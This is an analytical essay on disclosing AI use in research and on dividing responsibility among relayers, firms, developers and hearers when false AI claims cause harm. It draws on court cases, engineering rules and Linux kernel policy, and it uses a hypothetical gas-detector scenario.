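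A template disclosure does little harm when the use of AI is minor, but it is a poor way to report an analysis. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Tiffany Leung (2026), writing for the publisher JMIR, wants authors to say more precisely what the tool did, where, and who verified it. If AI generated or analysed data, they should report this in the Methods section, as they would with any other instrument. Reviewers could then spend their limited time on the parts that most need checking.

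Her reply is convincing as long as the answers have to differ from paper to paper. A disclosure such as "ChatGPT wrote the code for the regression, and the second author reran it on last year's data" is hard to copy into another paper without lying. It also identifies someone reviewers can question.

*AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that two medical journals now require an AI statement in every paper they publish. This will produce more boilerplate, but readers will no longer have to guess whether a missing statement means that AI wasn't used or that its use wasn't disclosed.

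### Burden

Disclosure also takes time. Heaton reports that the researchers who have gained most from AI are the most worried about the paperwork. Manusights estimates that writing a disclosure takes 30 to 60 minutes, which is little for a paper that took a year. Complying with a rule that requires disclosing every prompt could take far longer, especially if an AI agent worked on the project for weeks.

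Hosseini (2025) argues in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that authors should be free to decide whether to mention help with writing. This is reasonable if the AI only helps with wording, since disclosure could then make readers trust an author less even though it gives them no information about her evidence. It is less reasonable if "writing assistance" includes drafting the discussion section, where authors say what their results mean.

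Most of the burden of disclosure comes from reconstructing months of work at the end. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. The record would include influences that most disclosures miss, such as a chatbot's advice to study one gene instead of another. It would also help researchers remember where their ideas came from. Elsevier, in its *Generative AI policies for journals*, tells authors to edit and adapt AI material thoroughly, but people who put an AI system's idea into their own words often forget its source, so they would do well to note it before they start rewriting.

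Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, proposes a much more demanding record, in which writing software would log each contribution by a person or a model and attach cryptographic proof that a human had taken a substantial part. He accepts that people could fake the edits. A bigger problem is that even genuine edits don't show that the person understood the text.

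Srivastava also proposes a measure of how unsure a reader is about who wrote a text, which he calls *authorship entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*a*) log *P*(*a*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability that *a* wrote the text, and the sum covers every possible author. With logarithms to base 2, a text that is equally likely to come from a person or from one particular model scores 1. A text scores 0 if the reader is certain who wrote it, whether that was a person or ChatGPT. The score measures uncertainty about who wrote the text, but not whether anyone will take responsibility for it. Journals routinely hold the people who sign a paper responsible for all of it without knowing who wrote it, which contradicts Srivastava's view that we can't assign responsibility without that knowledge.

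### When silence is misconduct

The academic publisher Frontiers objects to treating every problem with AI as misconduct. *AI in research* (2026), an article on its website, points out that AI use is now normal in research but the limits of acceptable use remain unclear. Punishing people for breaking an unclear rule is unfair, and it gives those who forgot to disclose AI use a reason to hide it.

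Policies differ on the consequences of breaking AI rules. PLOS's general policy treats any breach of its AI rules as misrepresentation, for which PLOS may retract the paper and notify the authors' employer. ICMJE says only that nondisclosure may count as misconduct "in some circumstances". Jackson and colleagues promise that using AI will carry no "penalty", but no journal can guarantee that readers won't think less of the authors.

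ICMJE's approach is the fairest of these, if editors say which circumstances they mean. An author who forgot that ChatGPT had suggested a paragraph should be able to add a correction without disgrace, but one who knowingly gives a false answer on the journal's form has lied. The researchers who submitted the SODA paper without reading it did something worse than either, and a perfect disclosure would not have excused it, because they asked experts to evaluate claims they had never considered themselves.

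PREreview is a site where researchers publish reviews of papers that have not yet appeared in journals. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, says the site wants to make AI use clear "without being punitive". Some reviews on the site look AI-written but don't say so. Some reviewers declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews in very quick succession. These reviewers have followed the disclosure rule, so the editors would learn more by asking them to explain a criticism from one of their reviews.

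## Who answers for a relayed AI claim

A junior engineer at a consulting firm asks ChatGPT where a client should mount its propylene detectors, and gets the answer that they should go near the ceiling because propylene is lighter than air. It is actually about one and a half times as heavy as air. The junior copies the answer into a draft report without mentioning ChatGPT. A senior engineer reads the draft, misses the error and signs it, and the client's plant manager follows the advice. When a pipe leaks, the gas spreads along the floor and ignites without setting off an alarm, and the fire injures a technician.

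The two engineers, their firm, OpenAI and the manager could all be responsible, though perhaps for different things.

### Blame, correction and liability

A person is to *blame* for the false claim if she should have prevented it. She has a *duty to correct* it if she must warn the people relying on it. She is *liable* for the harm if she has to compensate the technician.

Suppose the senior had looked up the density in the supplier's data sheet, and the supplier had misprinted it. She would have done nothing wrong, but she would have to phone the manager as soon as she learned of the misprint. If she had left the firm by then, someone else at the firm would have to call. The firm might also have to pay for an employee's carelessness even if its managers had been careful.

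If ChatGPT had correctly recommended mounting the detectors near the floor, there would be no mistake to correct or pay for, but the manager could still blame the senior for signing unchecked advice.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court rejected the defence that a claim was right even though its source was false. A trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing. She denied using AI for her research, but the judges thought she had either used it and lied or invented the cases deliberately. She argued that the legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". She had also misstated the law, writing that councils must provide such housing when the statute uses the word "may".

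### The people who pass it on

The engineers are the obvious people to hold responsible, because they could have checked a data sheet and the manager relied on their word. The High Court reasoned similarly that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for relying on a trainee's work.

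By this reasoning, not knowing that the junior had used ChatGPT doesn't excuse the senior. In the same judgment, the court decided a second case, about a solicitor whose client was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. The client had researched the law with AI tools, and the solicitor repeated the results in a witness statement. Of the 45 citations in the papers, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge reading the papers, so the court had little reason to suspect deliberate fraud. The client apologised and tried to take all the blame, but the court still referred the solicitor to his regulator.

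Relayers can object that some of the blame they take belongs to someone else. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, imagine scholars who unknowingly repeat ideas from an obscure 1975 paper. The scholars could put some of the blame on a colleague who had passed the ideas off as his own, but if the ideas came from ChatGPT, that share of the blame seems to disappear, because ChatGPT is not a moral agent.

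This is plausible when the scholars had no practical way to find the paper. It is much less plausible for the density of propylene, which the senior could have looked up in a minute. She is to blame for not doing so, whether or not ChatGPT can share the blame. How much someone is to blame for relaying a mistake should depend mainly on how easily they could have found it.

People who relay AI claims have to check what they can, say what they haven't checked, and respond honestly to challenges. The barrister also failed to respond honestly. After the council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the five cases, she drafted a reply that described the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. An earlier judge had called that description "grossly unprofessional".

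### The firm

The firm decides how many reports its senior engineers sign in a week, which AI tools its staff use, and who checks the results. It also collects the fee, and it may be the only party still around when someone discovers a mistake years later.

In *Ayinde*, the judges decided against contempt proceedings partly because the people who had trained and supervised the barrister might share the fault. The barrister said nobody had checked her written work, though her chambers disputed her account of her supervision. The judges warned that future hearings would examine whether heads of chambers and managing partners had made sure their lawyers understood their duties.

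Repeated mistakes also suggest a problem with the institution. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a child. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 judgment that does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the *Guardian* understands that the false case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) reports that in July the CPS admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

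The main argument against holding the firm responsible is that it can excuse individuals. A firm can check the density of propylene only by having someone look it up, and the senior has less reason to check if she knows the firm will take the consequences. Staff may also ignore good rules.

Deloitte's review of the Australian welfare compliance system shows how much a firm can correct. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling the client. Besides citing nonexistent papers, the published report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

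The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded it. Deloitte also corrected the references and the case summary, and said that its findings were unaffected. That may be true, but for that the department had to rely on a review that Deloitte's own Chief Risk Officer directed. The refund would not have helped welfare recipients if the findings had been wrong.

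To prevent such mistakes, a firm could require juniors to mark AI-generated claims and could give seniors enough time to check them. It should also keep a list of who received each report so that it can send corrections.

### The developer

OpenAI can do the most to stop the mistake from recurring. It may be able to fix the answer for everyone who asks, while an engineer who checks one answer protects one client. It also has far more information than any single user about how often its model is wrong.

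US law is unclear on when a chatbot's developer is liable for harm. *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) discusses a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had talked to an AI character for months. The judge allowed negligence and product liability claims against the developer, Character Technologies, to proceed, but the case settled in January 2026. No court has decided whether chatbot output falls under Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for information that others provide. In Britain, a legal taskforce has consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms (Pratt, 2026, *Lawyers using AI*).

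The claim against OpenAI over the gas detectors is weaker than the claim against Character Technologies, because ChatGPT's answer went through two engineers before it reached the plant. OpenAI knew nothing about the plant, and it warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If OpenAI had to pay whenever a professional passed on a false answer unread, it might stop ChatGPT from answering engineering questions, including the many it gets right.

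A warning should count for less when the company's advertising contradicts it. A developer that sold a gas-safety tool and told customers they didn't need an engineer to check its advice would deserve much of the blame. Developers generally should test their systems on professional questions, publish the error rates and fix the mistakes users report. But OpenAI can't correct the engineers' report, because it doesn't know who has read it.

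### The hearer

The manager has his own responsibilities because other people depend on him. The technician never saw the report, while the manager probably had the supplier's data sheet on file. Hearers sometimes catch mistakes that relayers missed, as the council's solicitor did in *Ayinde*.

This checking is a burden, however. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *Guardian* report on the barrister Matthew Lee, who says that barristers now have to spend time checking whether the authorities in their case papers are real. Lee's tracker lists 101 confirmed, suspected or disputed AI-related errors in UK cases.

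The manager can reply that he hired engineers so that he wouldn't have to check such things. The engineers also withheld a reason to doubt the advice by not mentioning ChatGPT. It would be perverse if they could shift blame onto him by hiding where the advice came from.

It seems fairer to hold a hearer responsible once he has reason to doubt the claim. The High Court took roughly this approach to the solicitor whose law centre had hired the barrister. He had relied on her as a specialist, and it hadn't occurred to him that she would cite fake cases. But the council's letter gave him reason to doubt them. He then approved her evasive reply, asking only for "I" and "me" to become "we", and in effect adopted it. The judges referred him to his regulator over his response to the letter, and over whether he had made sure she was competent. They found no fault with his paralegal, who had passed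 every query to him or the barrister and followed his instructions.

### What a signature requires

Professions often settle in advance who will answer for a document by requiring someone to sign it. Branum points out that one can rarely tell from a text whether a person wrote it or knowingly presented it as her own. A signature at least identifies someone who knowingly presented the text as her own.

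English lawyers may soon have a rule of this kind for AI. *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, proposed no further AI rules for documents that name the lawyer taking professional responsibility. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports an exception under which lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. This makes sense because a witness statement is supposed to contain what the witness remembers, and no lawyer can vouch for that. The law firm Weightmans said the council's final report was due later in 2026.

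The penalties for lawyers depend partly on what they knew. An English lawyer who carelessly cites fake cases may have to pay the other side's costs and answer to her regulator. She can be held in contempt of court, and jailed for up to two years, only if she knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. In *Ayinde*, the barrister and the law centre each had to pay £2,000. A US judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for fictitious citations, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

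The CPS prosecutor seems to have faced lighter consequences. In its judgment of 29 October 2026, the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference, because the legal principles she had relied on were not wrong. Rose reports that the court indicated no further action. In *Ayinde*, the court had said that a public telling-off would rarely be enough when a lawyer puts fake material before a court. *Ayinde* was about the lawyers' conduct, while the CPS case was about whether the decision to prosecute was lawful. Even so, a prosecutor who reads both judgments might conclude that a fictitious case matters less if her argument turns out to be right.

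US engineers have a stricter rule. An engineer may put her seal on a document only if she was in *responsible charge* of the work, meaning that she directed it and made or supervised the engineering decisions. North Carolina's licensing board, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), requires her to be able to reproduce an AI system's output without AI and to answer questions about her decisions. She must also keep records of the system's inputs and outputs. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors is less specific, saying that engineers must review AI output and are ultimately responsible for any work they seal.

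The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied the principle to an imaginary case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An engineer whose mentor had retired used AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design documents. She checked the report's key facts against journal articles but only skimmed the designs, in which the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's ethics board thought she had checked the report adequately, but criticised her for uploading the client's private information and leaving out citations. It condemned her for sealing the designs without having been in responsible charge.

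The board was less clear about disclosure. It concluded that she had no duty to tell the client she had used AI unless their contract required it, yet it wrote in its discussion that AI had shaped the work so much that disclosure was warranted. The discussion is more convincing, because the client had noticed that the report seemed to have two authors, and if he had known why, he would have had reason to check the designs more closely.

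Programmers who contribute to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also sign for what they submit. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line certifying, among other things, that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line and requires a human to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug should also try to write a *reproducer*, a test that makes the bug appear. Other programmers can run the test, which gives them better evidence of the bug than a signature would.

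The Linux kernel's rules on disclosure have been less stable. An earlier version of its documentation page on AI assistants required an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping it because contributors didn't follow the rule consistently and nobody was sure what the information was for. In *Re*, a reply on the developers' mailing list, Pinchart (2026) pointed out that a separate page still asked contributors to disclose such tools. By November the page on AI assistants no longer included the requirement.

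| | Who answers | Checking | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English lawyers** | The lawyer who uses the research | Against authoritative sources | None for most signed documents, under the council's proposal |
| **North Carolina engineers** | The engineer who seals the work | Able to reproduce the output without AI | Records required, but no general duty to tell clients |
| **Deloitte in Australia** | The firm | To professional quality standards | Firm's own policy to tell the client |
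| **Linux contributors** | The person who signs off | Review of all AI-generated code | Openness about the tools used |

Most of these rules emphasize checking over disclosure. That is reasonable if the signer has checked, since the client can then rely on her work wherever the draft came from. But a signature looks the same whether she spent a day on the document or a minute, so clients also need a way to find out which. North Carolina's records would let them do so, at least after a dispute begins.

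### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argues that accounts blaming the pilots drew attention away from the automation that had left them unprepared to take over.

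Signature rules could do the same to experts. Suppose the consulting firm gives the senior 40 AI-drafted reports a week, each of which takes two hours to check. In a 40-hour week she can check 20 of them. If she signs all 40, the firm gets twice as many signed reports, and she takes the blame for any mistakes in the 20 she didn't check. This would also widen the testimony gap that Sparrow and Flenady describe, because nobody could defend half of the signed reports.

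Defenders of strict responsibility can reply that she doesn't have to sign. Professional rules support her, since North Carolina's board tells engineers not to use AI on projects where they lack established competence. She could send back 20 reports unsigned, or sign them with a note listing the parts she hasn't checked. Similarly, the Linux documentation requires an AI assistant to say so if it couldn't build or test its fix.

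This reply works well for independent experts. Nobody forced Autenrieth to work for 3M, and he could have declined to vouch for anything he had not worked through. It works less well for an employee who would lose her job if she refused, or for a trainee who doesn't yet know what she can't assess. The senior's refusal also achieves little if the firm finds someone else to sign.

So the reply succeeds only if she can refuse without serious consequences and has the time and information to decide. If the firm took those away, it should bear most of the blame. She would still bear some, because a client who sees an engineer's seal doesn't know she was under pressure. She would bear much more if she had said nothing to anyone, or if the unchecked advice could obviously kill someone.

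If an AI system becomes better than any engineer at predicting how gas spreads through a building, a rule that the engineer must be able to reproduce its output would keep a useful safety tool out of her reports. She could instead vouch for narrower claims that she can defend herself, such as that she entered the correct floor plan and that the system's predictions matched measurements in 190 of 200 test buildings. The manager would then know that he was relying on the system's record, and could decide whether it was good enough for his plant.

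### Dividing responsibility for the detectors

Each of the four views gives a different answer for the misplaced gas detectors.

| Who should answer | Blame for the false claim | Correction | Liability to the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relayers** | The senior, then the junior | The engineers warn the manager | The engineers or their insurers |
| **Firm** | The firm, for weak checking | The firm recalls the report | The firm |
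| **Developer** | OpenAI | OpenAI fixes the model | OpenAI |
| **Hearer** | The manager | The manager moves the detectors | The manager's company |

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to divide responsibility among several parties. They measure a party's causal contribution to a harm as:

chance of the harm as things happened − chance of the harm without that party's relevant decisions

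A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this number if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through certification or compensation schemes, but did not.

Suppose the misplaced detectors made the chance of a fire 50 percent, and that it would have been 5 percent if any one of the junior, the senior, the manager or OpenAI had got the density right. Each one's contribution is the difference, 0.45. If all four could have foreseen the harm and no responsibility is assigned to institutions, each bears a quarter of it. This equal split seems wrong, because the senior had promised the client a checked report and OpenAI had not. Hu and colleagues also score responsibility on separate dimensions, such as law and professional practice, but someone has to choose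 how to weight them.

Blame should depend on what people promised as well as what they caused. On that basis, the senior deserves most of the blame, since she signed advice that any data sheet would have contradicted. The junior deserves some for copying an answer without checking it and for not telling the senior where it came from. Unlike the paralegal in *Ayinde*, the junior gave her supervisor no chance to ask. If she had written "from ChatGPT, not checked" in the margin, her share would be small. The manager deserves little unless he had read the data sheet or had some other reason for doubt.

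The duty to correct the claim doesn't depend on these shares. Whoever discovers the mistake first should tell the others, and the firm must make sure the warning reaches the manager. He must then warn his staff and move the detectors, even though the mistake wasn't his. The firm should normally compensate the technician, because it sold the advice and controlled the checking. The technician's employer may also owe him compensation, and could try to recover it from the firm.

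The division of blame changes if the false claim came from a complex gas simulation that neither engineer could assess, and the firm had ordered them to use it. The firm would then deserve most of the blame, along with the developer if it had exaggerated the simulation's accuracy. The senior engineer would be at fault for signing without saying she couldn't check the result. If she had said so, the manager could have had the detectors tested with a harmless tracer gas before anyone's safety depended on them.
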